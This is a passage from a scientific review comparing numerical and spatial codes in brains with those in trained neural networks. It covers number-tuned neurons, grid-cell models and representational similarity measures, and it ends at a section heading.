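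These experiments suggest that the brain may reuse its navigation system for abstract information, but they don't show a periodic code for any single quantity. A sixfold signal in the value experiment means that activity depends on how two values change relative to each other, not that it repeats as one value rises from 10 to 20 to 30. The sixfold analysis can't test for a periodic code for number, because a single quantity can only go up or down. Those two directions are 180 degrees apart, and six times 180 is three full turns, so the formula predicts the same signal for both.

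The closest result for a single quantity comes from an experiment with rats that Pezzulo and colleagues describe. The rats pressed a lever to start a tone whose pitch changed continuously, and released the lever when the tone reached a target pitch. Some entorhinal and hippocampal neurons were active at particular pitches, including cells with grid-like or place-like firing in ordinary space. Some of the neurons responded at several pitches, but several peaks don't make a periodic code unless their arrangement repeats or fits a slice through a lattice. The result does show that cells of the navigation system can respond to a one-dimensional quantity unrelated to place.

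## Recordings of number in animals and people

Neuroscientists have found number-tuned neurons, which each have one preferred number, and monotonic neurons, which fire steadily faster or slower as the number grows. Nobody appears to have reported a neuron whose firing repeats at regular intervals along the sequence of numbers. But few experiments could have detected one, because most used only a handful of small numbers, often shown as dots.

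### Neurons with a preferred number

In the usual experiment, an animal sees a sample of dots, remembers it for about a second, and responds only when a later picture has the same number of dots. The experimenters vary the dots' size, total area and density so that only the number reliably identifies a match. Researchers first reported number-tuned neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys in 2002. Nieder and Miller (2003) then found, in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, that the tuning curves widen as the preferred number rises, so a neuron that prefers four is less selective than one that prefers two.

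Crows also have neurons with a preferred number. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* (Ditz and Nieder, 2020) reports recordings of 376 neurons in two crows that saw one to four dots, either all at once or one after another. While the dots were on the screen, 12% of the neurons had a preferred number for dots that appeared together and 17% for dots that appeared in sequence, with little overlap between the two groups. During the memory delay, 10% had a preferred number whichever way the dots had appeared. When a crow answered wrongly, the neurons' response to their preferred number was 78% to 84% of its level on correct trials.

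The endbrains of birds and mammals have evolved separately for more than 320 million years, and birds have no six-layered cortex. If their common ancestor had no number-tuned neurons, these neurons are a case of convergent evolution, and in both groups each neuron's response peaks at a single number. But the laboratories trained both animals on nearly the same task, so some of the similarity may come from the training.

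### The compressed number line

Animals and people make the same two kinds of error when they judge dots without counting. They confuse numbers that are close together more often than numbers that are far apart (the distance effect), and for a given difference they make more errors with larger numbers (the size effect). Both follow from Weber's law, in which the smallest noticeable difference, ΔI, is a constant fraction of the quantity I:

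ΔI / I = c

Fechner's law adds that the sensation of number grows with the logarithm of the actual number, as though the numbers lay on a line that becomes more crowded towards its upper end. On such a line, 5 and 6 are as far apart as 50 and 60, because both pairs have a ratio of 1.2. A dial with a period of 10 treats the same pairs very differently:

| Pair | Distance on a logarithmic line | Turn of a period-10 dial |
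|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 0.18 | 36° |
| 50 and 51 | 0.02 | 36° |
| 50 and 60 | 0.18 | 0° |

The line almost merges 50 with 51 and separates 50 from 60, while the dial does the reverse.

Nieder (2020), in *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, compared the Weber fraction, c, in people, monkeys and crows. For samples of 4 to 30 dots, shown too briefly to count, it was 0.55 in both people and monkeys. A person who has seen 20 dots will therefore notice a difference about half the time if the next picture has 31 dots, or 13. The fraction was 1.42 in crows, but they had faced easier comparisons and so had less need to be precise. For samples of 2 to 5 dots, it was 0.36 in monkeys and 0.49 in crows.

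The neurons' tuning curves have the same features as these errors, overlapping most for neighbouring numbers and widening as numbers grow. However, a number line in the brain doesn't rule out circular codes, since language models have both.

### Neurons that rise or fall with number

Several models of counting begin with neurons that add up what is in view. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Roitman, Brannon and Platt, 2007) looked for such neurons in the parietal cortex of two monkeys. The researchers showed 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots in the part of the visual field each neuron responded to. The monkeys only had to move their eyes to a target on the other side, but the number of dots predicted the size of their reward.

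Of the 57 neurons, 35 changed their firing with the number of dots, and 30 of those responded most to either the smallest or the largest number. In a separate regression, firing rose with number in 14 neurons and fell in 17. Most neurons responded in the same way whether a number predicted a large reward or a small one, so expected reward doesn't explain the effect.

*Monotonic Coding* suggests that number-tuned neurons get their input from monotonic neurons, whose firing steadily rises or falls as number increases. A cell that needs input from both a rising neuron and a falling one will respond most to intermediate numbers. Monotonic neurons are also easy to mistake for number-tuned ones, since a neuron that fires faster with every extra dot will seem to prefer five if five is the largest number tested.

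Birds also have monotonic neurons. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* reports recordings from 467 neurons in a visual area of the pigeon's brain. The firing of 191 neurons depended on the number of items, rising with number in 155 and falling in 36. The researchers did not separately classify any as having a preferred number.

### Number units in image networks

Artificial networks that process images can develop a similar code. In 2019, Nasr and colleagues showed patterns of dots to a network trained to recognise objects in photographs but not to count. Some of its units responded most strongly to a particular number, and their tuning followed Weber's law. In 2021, Kim and colleagues found number-tuned units even in untrained networks with random weights. They traced the tuning to combinations of units whose activity rises or falls as number increases, much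 as models of the brain propose.

Critics objected to the 2019 analysis because it tested a very large number of units on a small set of images. If a test wrongly passes one unit in a hundred, a layer of 40,000 units will contain about 400 apparent number detectors by chance. Retesting the units on new images would remove most of these.

Even if the tuning is real, it also appears in untrained networks. A network doesn't have to learn about objects or numbers to develop it, so the similarity between networks and brains is poor evidence that the same pressure shaped both. The similarity is still informative about periodic codes, because image networks and brains both receive dots and develop tuning curves with single peaks, whereas language models receive numerals and develop circular codes. The form in which numbers are presented may therefore matter more than whether the learner is a brain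 or a machine.

### Dots and numerals in the human brain

People can read numerals, so recordings from people offer a closer comparison with language models. *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues, 2018) reports recordings from 585 neurons in nine epilepsy patients. The neurons were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. The patients did addition and subtraction with the numbers 1 to 5, shown as dots on half the trials and as numerals on the other half. About 16% of the neurons responded most strongly to a particular number of dots, but only 3% responded most strongly to a particular numeral, and six neurons responded selectively to both.

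The dot neurons responded less the further a number was from their preferred number. The numeral neurons responded much less to every number except their preferred one, and distance made little difference. A classifier identified the number 66% of the time from the activity of the dot neurons and 39% of the time from that of the numeral neurons, compared with 20% for guessing. Most dot neurons preferred five, the largest number in the experiment, so some of them may have been monotonic, responding more as the number increased.

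Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*, extended the range to 0–9 with 801 neurons from 17 patients, who judged whether each number was odd or even. They found 121 neurons selective for dots and 15 for numerals. Zero was the most common preferred number in both groups (25 dot neurons and 6 numeral neurons). The dot neurons that preferred zero also responded more to one dot than to two, which suggests that the brain treats zero dots as a small quantity and not just as the absence of a picture. Kutter and colleagues note that researchers have also found responses to the empty set in monkeys, crows and an image network.

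The numeral neurons are the relevant ones to compare with language models, which work with written numbers, but the first study had only 16 and the second 15. Both studies recorded outside the parietal and prefrontal areas that researchers usually consider the core of the brain's number system.

Signals from the whole brain suggest more overlap between dots and numerals than single neurons do. Marlair, Crollen and Lochy (2022), in *A shared numerical magnitude representation evidenced by the distance effect*, used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity through the scalp while presenting a rapid stream of numbers. The numbers appeared as randomly mixed numerals, words, dot patterns and finger patterns, and every fifth item had a different value from the rest. The EEG contained a rhythm at the rate of these changes, so the brain had registered the number across all four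 formats. Separate groups of neurons could produce such a signal if they lie close together, or the overlap could be in regions where the patients had no electrodes.

### Maps of number

Functional MRI has revealed maps in some parts of the cortex where the preferred number changes gradually across the surface. Van Dijk, de Jong and colleagues (2022), in *Intracranial recordings show evidence of numerosity tuning in human parietal cortex*, checked one of these maps with electrodes in three patients who viewed 1 to 7 dots and, as a comparison, 20. In the two patients with electrodes over the map, they found sites that responded selectively to number but not to faces, houses or letters. One site preferred seven dots and another preferred a single dot.

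Maps for written numbers have been harder to find. Valério, Debray and colleagues (2026), in *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain*, scanned 20 adults with a 7-tesla MRI scanner. The participants saw the integers from 0 to 5 and the fractions 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/2 and 5/2, and judged whether each number was larger or smaller than the one before. They were slower and less accurate when the two numbers were close in value, including when one was an integer and the other a fraction.

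The largest component of the variation in brain activity separated fractions from integers, and the second arranged both kinds of number in nearly the right order of size. Together the two components explained 36% of the variation. In the anterior part of the parietal number area, small numbers activated patches at the front and larger numbers activated patches further back. The correlation between a patch's preferred integer and its preferred fraction was 0.69 there, but 0.09 across all the areas that respond to mathematics. A similar map appeared in 14 of the 20 participants for integers and 15 for fractions.

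The shared map may depend on the task, which required participants to compare fractions with integers. *Rational numbers*, a review of brain imaging, cites studies in which fractions and whole numbers produced different patterns in the parietal and prefrontal cortex. Valério and colleagues respond that the best-known of these studies, by DeWolf and colleagues, presented the two kinds of number in separate runs, so participants never had to put them on one scale.

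The number line also appeared bent in several analyses. Valério and colleagues warn that the bend may be an artefact of fitting many distances into two dimensions, much as principal component analysis can produce false waves, so the bend isn't evidence of a circle.

In *Cortical localization and dynamics of elementary mathematical concepts*, Debray, Karami and colleagues added geometric shapes to the comparison. People rated concepts that share a number, such as "three", "third" and "triangle", as similar. Brain activity differed between integers, fractions and shapes within about 230 milliseconds, whether participants saw words or symbols. Similarity between numbers can therefore follow relations other than size, but the relation between "three" and "triangle" is a shared number, which is not periodic.

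### Odd and even

A neuron that responded to all even numbers would have a period of 2, so research on parity comes closest to a test for a periodic code. Guillaume, Poncin and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring spontaneous and automatic processing of magnitude and parity information*, showed people ten digits a second while recording EEG. The participants had no numerical task. In one condition, every eighth digit was even and the rest were odd, or the reverse. If the brain distinguishes odd from even, the EEG should contain a rhythm at 1.25 Hz, an eighth of the presentation rate.

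Guillaume and colleagues recorded a response over the back of the right hemisphere. It averaged 2.50 for parity and 2.01 for small against large digits, where values above 1.82 counted as significant. When they split the digits into two arbitrary groups, the response was 1.23, below the threshold, but these control recordings still had some peaks at the expected frequencies. Part of the parity response may therefore come from learning which digits are common in the stream.

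The experiment used only eight single digits, so it can't show whether the response to odd numbers continues beyond 9. It also can't distinguish a circle from a stored label. *On the neuro-cognitive foundations of basic auditory number processing* cites evidence that people retrieve parity from memory instead of dividing by 2. Guillaume and colleagues note that people classify 2, 4 and 8 as even, and 3, 5 and 7 as odd, faster than they classify other digits. On a period-2 circle, 4 and 6 would have the same position and should take equally long to classify. I think the reaction times support labels better than a circle.

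### Tens and units

People seem to process the digits of a two-digit number separately. *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines* describes experiments by Nuerk, Weger and Willmes in which people chose the larger of two numbers. They were faster and more accurate with 42 and 57 than with 47 and 62, though the numbers in each pair differ by 15. In the first pair, the larger number has both the larger tens digit and the larger units digit, while in the second it has the larger tens digit but the smaller units digit. If people only compared positions on a single number line, the units digits shouldn't make this difference.

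Arithmetic provides similar evidence. In the addition experiment described in *Categorical and continuous*, the extra difficulty of carrying depended on the sum of the units digits. In *Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic*, people's responses to a wrong product depended on how its digits related to those of the right one, and the paper concludes that people represent the tens and units of products separately.

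A separate code for the units digit would be periodic in a limited sense, since the activity representing the 7 in 47 should return for 57 and 67. But the experiments suggest a short number line that restarts every ten numbers, with 0 and 9 at opposite ends, rather than a circle, where they would be neighbours.

The two arrangements would have different spectra. If a neuron's activity rose evenly from 0 to 9 and then dropped to its starting level, about 63% of the power would be at a period of 10, 18% at a period of 5, 16% at periods of 3⅓ and 2½ combined, and only 3% at a period of 2. A brain could therefore process decimal digits separately without the strong period-2 component found in many language models. However, all of this evidence comes from behaviour or from differences between easy and hard problems, and none of it identifies neurons that respond to a particular units digit.

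### The missing test for a periodic code

To recognise a repeating pattern, an experimenter needs at least two full cycles of it. The main experiments cover the following ranges:

| Study | Numbers | Full cycles of period 2 | Full cycles of period 5 | Full cycles of period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditz and Nieder | 1–4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kutter and colleagues, 2018 | 1–5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Valério and colleagues | 0–5, plus fractions | 3 | 1 | 0 |
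| van Dijk and colleagues | 1–7, plus 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Kutter and colleagues, 2024 | 0–9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

None of these recordings could reveal a period of 10, because a neuron that fired for 3, 13, 23 and 33 would look like an ordinary neuron that responds most to 3. Roitman and colleagues used a wider range, but their five numbers were all even, so they could not have detected a period of 2.

Some experiments with monkeys and crows use up to 30 dots, but dots are unsuitable for testing whether the brain has a period-10 code. People and monkeys often can't tell 20 dots from any number between about 13 and 31. That range covers nearly two cycles of the code, so the brain has no reliable last digit to represent. Numerals don't have this problem, because a reader knows exactly which number is on the screen.

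Methods of analysis can also hide a second peak. Researchers usually define a neuron's preferred number as the one it responds to most strongly, then average the curves of all neurons that share a preference. A neuron that fires for both 2 and 7 would count as preferring one of them, and its other peak would shrink in the average. Valério and colleagues fitted a single-peaked curve to each patch of cortex and discarded the patches where the fit was poor. Each patch also contains many neurons, so repeating responses with different phases could cancel out, as the position signals of grid cells do.

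The 2024 recordings could have revealed a period of 2, but Kutter and colleagues excluded neurons that responded to parity because they wanted to isolate responses to quantity. Without the exclusions for parity or for the style of the display, the number of selective neurons rises from 121 to 129 for dots and from 15 to 21 for numerals. They don't report how many of the six extra numeral neurons responded to parity. Any that did would be hard to interpret, because the patients had to decide whether the number was odd or even, and the neurons might have represented the answer.

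In those recordings, the activity for two numbers from 1 to 9 differed more the further apart the numbers were. This is evidence against a strong period-10 circle, on which 1 and 9 would be closer together than 1 and 6. But a small circle could exist alongside a larger number line without reversing this trend.

An adaptation experiment could test for a periodic code for a single quantity, which the sixfold analysis that Nitsch and colleagues applied to value can't do. In adaptation, the brain's response to a repeated item weakens, then recovers when a different item appears. Valério and colleagues report that Jacob and Nieder used adaptation with fractions and found that the parietal response recovered more when the new fraction was further from the old one. A similar experiment with whole numbers could repeat 47 many times, then show 52 or 57. If the brain represents numbers along a line,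 the response should recover more for 57, because it is further from 47. If it uses a code with a period of 10, the response should recover less for 57, because 57 has the same phase as 47. The repeated shape of the 7 could also reduce recovery for 57, so the experimenters would need to show 47 as a numeral and the new numbers as words, a change of format that Jacob and Nieder have already used.

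## Grid patterns in networks trained to track position

Since 2018, several groups have trained artificial networks on path integration, the task that most theories assign to grid cells. If this training reliably produced a hexagonal code, that would suggest that the task itself requires one. Most of the networks learn to track position, but whether they develop grid patterns depends largely on the form of the position output they are trained to produce.

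### The first trained networks

The experiments share a basic design. A simulated animal wanders around an arena, and a recurrent network, which carries activity over from one step to the next, receives the animal's velocity at each step and has to output its position. After training, researchers map each unit's average activity across the floor and look for a lattice. Most use a grid score, which is high if the map's spatial autocorrelation matches itself when rotated by 60 or 120 degrees but not by 30, 90 or 150 degrees.

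In *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks of 100 units to output an animal's x and y coordinates. The units' activity could be positive or negative, and training penalised large weights and high activity as well as errors in position. Some units were active at positions that formed a regular lattice, which Cueva and Wei identified by inspecting maps of the activity. The lattices were roughly rectangular in square arenas and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas rats' grid cells form triangular lattices even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei suggested that the rats' experience of other enclosures might explain the difference, and that rats raised in a single square enclosure might develop square lattices.

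*Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018), a paper from a team at DeepMind, reported hexagonal patterns in a square arena. The team trained an LSTM to output the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. A layer of 512 units sat between the LSTM and these outputs, and the team applied dropout to it, silencing half the units at random at each step. In this layer, 129 units had higher grid scores than expected from shuffled maps. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, so neighbouring clusters differed by a ratio of about 1.5, as grid modules do in rats. The proportion of grid-like units was similar in 100 repeated training runs, but the patterns did not appear without dropout or a similar constraint.

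Banino and colleagues then built the network into an agent that had to find a goal. When they replaced the stored code for the goal with the code for another place, the agent went to that place and circled it. Silencing the most grid-like units in the goal code reduced the agent's average score to 126, compared with 152 when they silenced other units. The agent therefore used these units to navigate, even if their firing was only roughly hexagonal.

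Researchers later disputed how hexagonal the patterns in the DeepMind network were. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, compared the network's units with maps of smoothed random noise, which consist of blobs of similar size, some of which form rough hexagons by chance. The units did not have higher grid scores than these maps. Shuffled maps had therefore been too weak a control, because smoothness could produce the pattern.

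### Why some targets favour one spacing

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation for the different lattices. They trained an LSTM, a simpler recurrent network, and a one-layer network that received place-cell activity but no velocity. All three developed the same patterns, which depended on the shape of the target place cells' firing fields and on whether the hidden units could have negative activity.

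| Target firing field | Hidden units | Pattern learned |
|---|---|---|
| Broad peak | Positive or negative | Square lattice |
| Peak with an inhibitory surround | Positive or negative | Irregular, partly periodic |
| Peak with an inhibitory surround | Never negative | Hexagonal lattice |

Each network has to reproduce the target activity from a weighted sum of its hidden units. Let pᵢ(x) be the activity of target cell i at position x. The similarity of the target code at two positions is then

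S(x, x′) = Σ pᵢ(x) · pᵢ(x′), summed over the target cells

With only one hidden unit, the most useful activity map is the eigenvector of S with the largest eigenvalue. If identical target cells cover the floor evenly, S depends only on the displacement between x and x′. This is the same translation symmetry that makes the months form a circle, and here it makes the eigenvectors plane waves. A wave's eigenvalue is proportional to |p̃(k)|², the power of a single target field at that wave's frequency, where k is 2π divided by the wavelength.

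For a Gaussian bump of width σ,

p̃(k) = exp(−σ²k²/2)

This is largest when k is zero, so the most useful map is constant, followed by the slowest waves that fit into the arena. A difference of Gaussians (DoG) subtracts a wider bump from a narrower one, which gives the field an inhibitory surround. If the bumps have equal volume and widths σ₁ and σ₂, then

p̃(k) = exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

The target acts as a bandpass filter, which mainly passes a limited band of frequencies, because the two terms cancel when k is zero and both vanish when k is large. With widths of 12 and 24 cm, the power peaks at a wavelength of about 78 cm. A wave twice as long has about 30% of the peak power, and a wave half as long has 11%.

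The training task has no preferred direction because the target fields are circular. All waves with the best wavelength are therefore equally useful, so an unconstrained network may learn any mixture of them, and most mixtures look irregular. The arena's walls restrict the choice when the best wavelength is long compared with the arena. Few such waves fit, and the main ones run parallel to the walls. Their sum is a square lattice. Sorscher and colleagues explain the square grids in Cueva and Wei's networks this way.

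### From waves to hexagons

A ban on negative activity makes some mixtures better than others. Sorscher and colleagues approximate the penalty for negative activity by a power series in the activity g. The term in g³ favours sets of three waves whose vectors add up to zero:

**k₁** + **k₂** + **k₃** = 0

Each vector points in the direction its wave repeats, and its length is the wave's k. Since the favoured waves all have the same wavelength, their vectors are equally long. Three equally long vectors add to zero only if they point 120 degrees apart, and three waves in those directions make a hexagonal lattice.

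A hexagonal lattice has an advantage over a square one because it needs less negative activity. If both have an average squared activity of 1, a square lattice made of two equal waves ranges from −2 to 2, while a hexagonal lattice made of three ranges from about −1.22 to 2.45. In the theory, other rules that treat positive and negative activity differently can also favour hexagons.

This derivation does not involve movement. The one-layer network develops hexagonal patterns without any velocity input, and Sorscher and colleagues accept in their 2023 paper that the existence of grid cells does not by itself imply path integration.

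The networks that do track position resemble the brain in other ways. In the 2023 paper, a recurrent network with non-negative activity and a small penalty on large weights continued to track position when the simulated animal walked beyond the arena used in training. Its stable states formed a torus, like the activity of a grid module in a rat. The connections of single units looked disordered, but when the researchers arranged the units on a sheet by the phases of their maps, units on average excited their neighbours and inhibited units further away. Velocity signals pushed the activity across the sheet in the right direction. Hand-built attractor models work in the same way. This match is better evidence for a shared mechanism than a resemblance between firing maps, although the comparison is with a model of the brain's circuit, not a complete wiring diagram.

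### The dispute over targets

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration to see how often they develop grid cells. They varied the architecture, activation function, optimizer and form of the output. A network passed the tracking test if its average error was below 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above a threshold, which they set at 0.8 in their main comparison.

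Most networks learned to track position, but few developed possible grid cells. Networks that output coordinates or Gaussian place cells did not develop lattices. Nearly all the networks with possible grid cells used a difference of softmaxes as the target, which is close to a difference of Gaussians (DoG) in which the two bumps have equal volume. The sweep concentrated on settings near those that had already produced grids, so a wider search would probably have found an even smaller proportion.

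They also found that the papers by Sorscher's group described a difference of Gaussians whose two bumps had equal height, while the code used a difference of softmaxes. Subtracting two bumps of equal height leaves no activity at the centre of the field, and the resulting spectrum is strongest at zero frequency. Networks trained on the equal-height target did not develop grids.

Even suitable DoG targets rarely produced good grid patterns. In a dense search of the range where the theory allows lattices, only one of 1,086 runs had better grid scores than networks trained on the difference of softmaxes. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds had poor scores. The theory therefore gives a necessary condition for lattices in these networks, but it doesn't predict which networks will learn one.

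Real place cells vary in the size and number of their fields, and they cluster around places such as walls and rewards. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target cells several fields of different sizes, the networks still tracked position accurately but no longer developed grids. Each network that did develop grids had only one module, and the grid spacing grew with the width of the target fields. Researchers could get a wide range of spacings by changing that width, so the spacing is an assumption of these models and not a prediction about the brain.

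Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher's group argued that the earlier theory already accounted for the failures. They also presented grids that were robust to small changes in the target's width, and new code that produced lattices from Gaussian targets.

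Schaeffer and colleagues tested both results. In the reply, the target fields ranged only from 11 to 13 cm in width. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied the width from 8 to 20 cm, grids still disappeared at some widths, even in networks with 4,096 units, the number used in the reply. The new code for Gaussian targets used an architecture similar to DeepMind's, with 50% dropout, and produced square lattices. Reducing the dropout or the learning rate, or changing the optimizer, removed the lattices without making the network worse at tracking position.

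They cited independent support from *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2022), in which networks with Gaussian targets developed lattices only after the researchers required them to preserve distances. Another result contradicts part of the hexagon theory. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to non-negative units, hexagonal scores rose, but square scores rose even more in the same networks.

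The two groups disagree more about how to describe what happens in these networks than about what happens. Schaeffer's group holds that the grid pattern comes from the targets, so the results are weak evidence about what path integration requires. Sorscher's group regards an inhibitory surround and non-negative firing as simple biological constraints under which path integrators develop hexagonal patterns. The 2023 paper lists non-negative firing but not the surround among its highlights, though its short summary calls both essential.

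Dorrell and Whittington think the need for finely tuned settings is not a decisive objection, since the brain could use those settings. They are more concerned about the choice of target output, because Gaussian curves fit recorded place cells better than curves with inhibitory surrounds. The evidence favours Schaeffer's group on the narrower question of whether path integration is enough to produce grid patterns. Fu and colleagues found a similar result when they trained networks on addition. The networks learned the usual number periods only when the tokenizer divided the answers into blocks. In both cases, the code depended on the form of the required output as well as on the task.

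### What path integration adds

Path integration still affects the grid cells that a model develops. Dorrell and Whittington point out that networks trained only to encode position, using DoG targets, produce hexagonal lattices in two orientations 30 degrees apart. Nobody has observed this arrangement within a module in animals. When the network must also integrate movement, the lattices align, so the same rule for each step can apply to all of them.

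Pettersen and colleagues used a different objective with the same limitation. They trained a code to preserve distances between nearby positions, without place-cell targets. According to Dorrell and Whittington, this objective is another bandpass filter. A very slow wave hardly changes within the neighbourhood where distances must be preserved, so it can't represent them, while a very fast wave makes the codes for nearby places too different. An intermediate frequency works best, and the size of the neighbourhood determines the spacing. Non-negative activity and a penalty on total activity produced hexagons, but the lattices did not align until the researchers added path integration.

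Path integration aligns the lattices, but these models produce several modules only when the objective is nonlinear or the researchers build the modules in. Xu and colleagues obtained several modules of hexagonal cells, but they had divided the units into modules beforehand. Their model tracked position over 500 steps when it re-encoded its estimate every 20 steps.

In the nonlinear objective that Dorrell, Whittington and others proposed, each pair of positions adds a penalty proportional to

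exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the two positions in the neural code, and σ sets the distance at which they become easy to distinguish. Increasing d from 0 to σ reduces this term from 1 to 0.61, while increasing it from 3σ to 4σ reduces the term by only about 0.01. The code therefore improves most when it separates positions that are still hard to distinguish.

In 2023, Schaeffer and others trained a recurrent network with a similar objective and no place-cell targets. They trained it to track movement, keep different positions apart, preserve local distances and use little of its capacity, with non-negative activity that was constant in total. Dorrell and Whittington report that the network developed several modules with aligned lattices. Both sides of the earlier dispute can accept this result, because it shows that position-tracking networks can develop grid cells without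 targets that favour one spacing, but only when the objective also rewards a good code for position.

Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are an accurate, nonlinearly decodable and biologically plausible code that supports path integration. This synthesis is reasonable, but no model of this kind yet explains all the main features of the grid system.

The trained networks lack the direction-sensitive partner cells that move the activity bump in attractor models. Networks that produce several modules don't need such cells because they use a different set of weights for each movement. Standard recurrent networks must process velocity through their units, but they tend to develop only one module and appear to integrate movement differently from attractor models. The theories also don't account for the irregular fields that grid cells have in three dimensions.

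### Band cells for movement, grid cells for distance

In some standard recurrent networks, cells with striped firing maps, called band cells, seem to do the path integration. Dorrell and Whittington cite two studies that found that such networks could track position without their grid cells. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 experiment by Sorscher and colleagues, in which removing the units with the highest grid scores impaired tracking, while removing those with the lowest had little effect. Band cells should have low grid scores, so if they did most of the path integration, removing the low-scoring units should have impaired tracking. The networks may have learned different mechanisms, or the low-scoring units removed may not have included the important band cells.

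Chu and colleagues proposed that band cells integrate movement and grid cells represent distance, which would explain why both cell types exist. In their simulations, tracking position took far fewer band cells than grid cells. With 400 or more neurons, a circuit in which band cells passed their signals to grid cells had errors between those of band cells alone and grid cells alone. The grid cells in this circuit do not make tracking more accurate, so they need another function.

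Chu and colleagues tested whether that function could be measuring distance. They constructed idealised populations of 32 cells and compared distances in each neural code with distances on the floor, measured either in a straight line or as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances. The second measure is called Manhattan distance because it is how far one would walk along a rectangular grid of streets.

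| Population | Error for straight-line distance | Error for Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| Grid cells | 0.180 | 0.326 |
| Band cells in two perpendicular directions | 0.224 | 0.080 |

Networks trained to preserve one of these distances developed the matching cell type. Their objective gave more weight to nearby positions, and their units' activity could not be negative, so the bandpass explanation probably applies to them too. If it does, the size of the neighbourhood would set the spacing of the pattern, and the type of distance would determine whether the pattern is hexagonal or striped.

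The proposal fits trained networks better than it fits the evidence from animals. Cueva and Wei noted that the bands recorded in rats are less distinct than those in their networks. The spike-timing evidence for attractor models also suggests that the grid system is directly involved in path integration, which the proposal assigns to band cells.

### Places inside language models

Language models learn about places from text rather than by moving through them. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of places and trained linear probes on the resulting activations. The probes recovered latitude and longitude well enough to draw a recognisable map of the world. Nonlinear probes were only slightly more accurate.

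A linear probe can succeed even when the code is made of waves, as Karkada and colleagues showed for calendar years. But the statistics of text give little reason to expect a lattice. If places occur together less often the farther apart they are, the longest waves are the strongest, as they are for a Gaussian target. No intermediate wavelength then dominates, and the longest waves alone give something close to an ordinary map.

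Models trained on sequences of moves have a task more like the rat's. Baumgartner and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models on paths through grid worlds, simple environments divided into squares. A model that learned to predict random walks developed a map-like representation of position, and by its middle layers it no longer depended on the earlier direction tokens. Models trained to produce shortest paths depended on those tokens in every layer.

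Nobody appears to have found a hexagonal code in a language model, whether it learned from ordinary text or from grid worlds. Hexagons may be the wrong pattern to look for. In the theory, they arise because activity can't be negative, a constraint that doesn't apply to a transformer's residual stream. Also, if each move in a grid world leads to one of four neighbouring squares, the fewest moves between two squares on an open board is their Manhattan distance. In the networks trained by Chu and colleagues, preserving that distance produced stripes.

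## Similarity scores across models and between models and brains

Some researchers argue for convergence without looking for a particular code. They give two systems the same items, measure how each system arranges them, and compare the arrangements with a single score. High scores across many models and brains would make a shared periodic code more plausible only if such a code affects the score.

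In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case that neural networks with different objectives, data and types of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", which they likened to Plato's ideal reality. Among 78 image models, those that performed well on more tasks arranged photographs more similarly to one another. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its arrangement of Wikipedia captions matched image models' arrangement of the corresponding pictures. They expected brains to follow the same trend, because brains also have to extract structure from images, text and sound.

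They derived convergence for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one picture and one caption. Two events then occur together equally often in pictures and in text. A model whose similarities match how often events occur together, relative to chance, therefore has the same geometry whether it learns from pictures or text. Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from a closely related statistic. For number codes, though, the derivation gives little reason to expect a language model to match a rat, because the rat has never seen decimal notation.

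Huh and colleagues acknowledged that real pictures and captions contain different information, and that their similarity scores between language and image models reached only 0.16 out of 1. Philosophical critics object to the interpretation more than to the scores. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but considers the Platonic interpretation unjustified. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that spurious correlations may explain part of the alignment.

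### Two measures that can disagree

The score of 0.16 is a nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item i, researchers find its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and count how many the two lists share:

overlap = average over all items of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement. Each model's vectors form a matrix, X or Y, with one row per item, and researchers subtract the average from each column. Linear CKA is then

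CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and rotating a model's vectors changes neither of them.

Suppose that two models each place six words on a line:

| | dog | wolf | rose | tulip | bus | tram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

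Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. With one dimension, linear CKA equals the squared correlation between the two rows of positions, which is 0.25. Both models place the same words together but arrange the three groups differently.

### How model size inflates the scores

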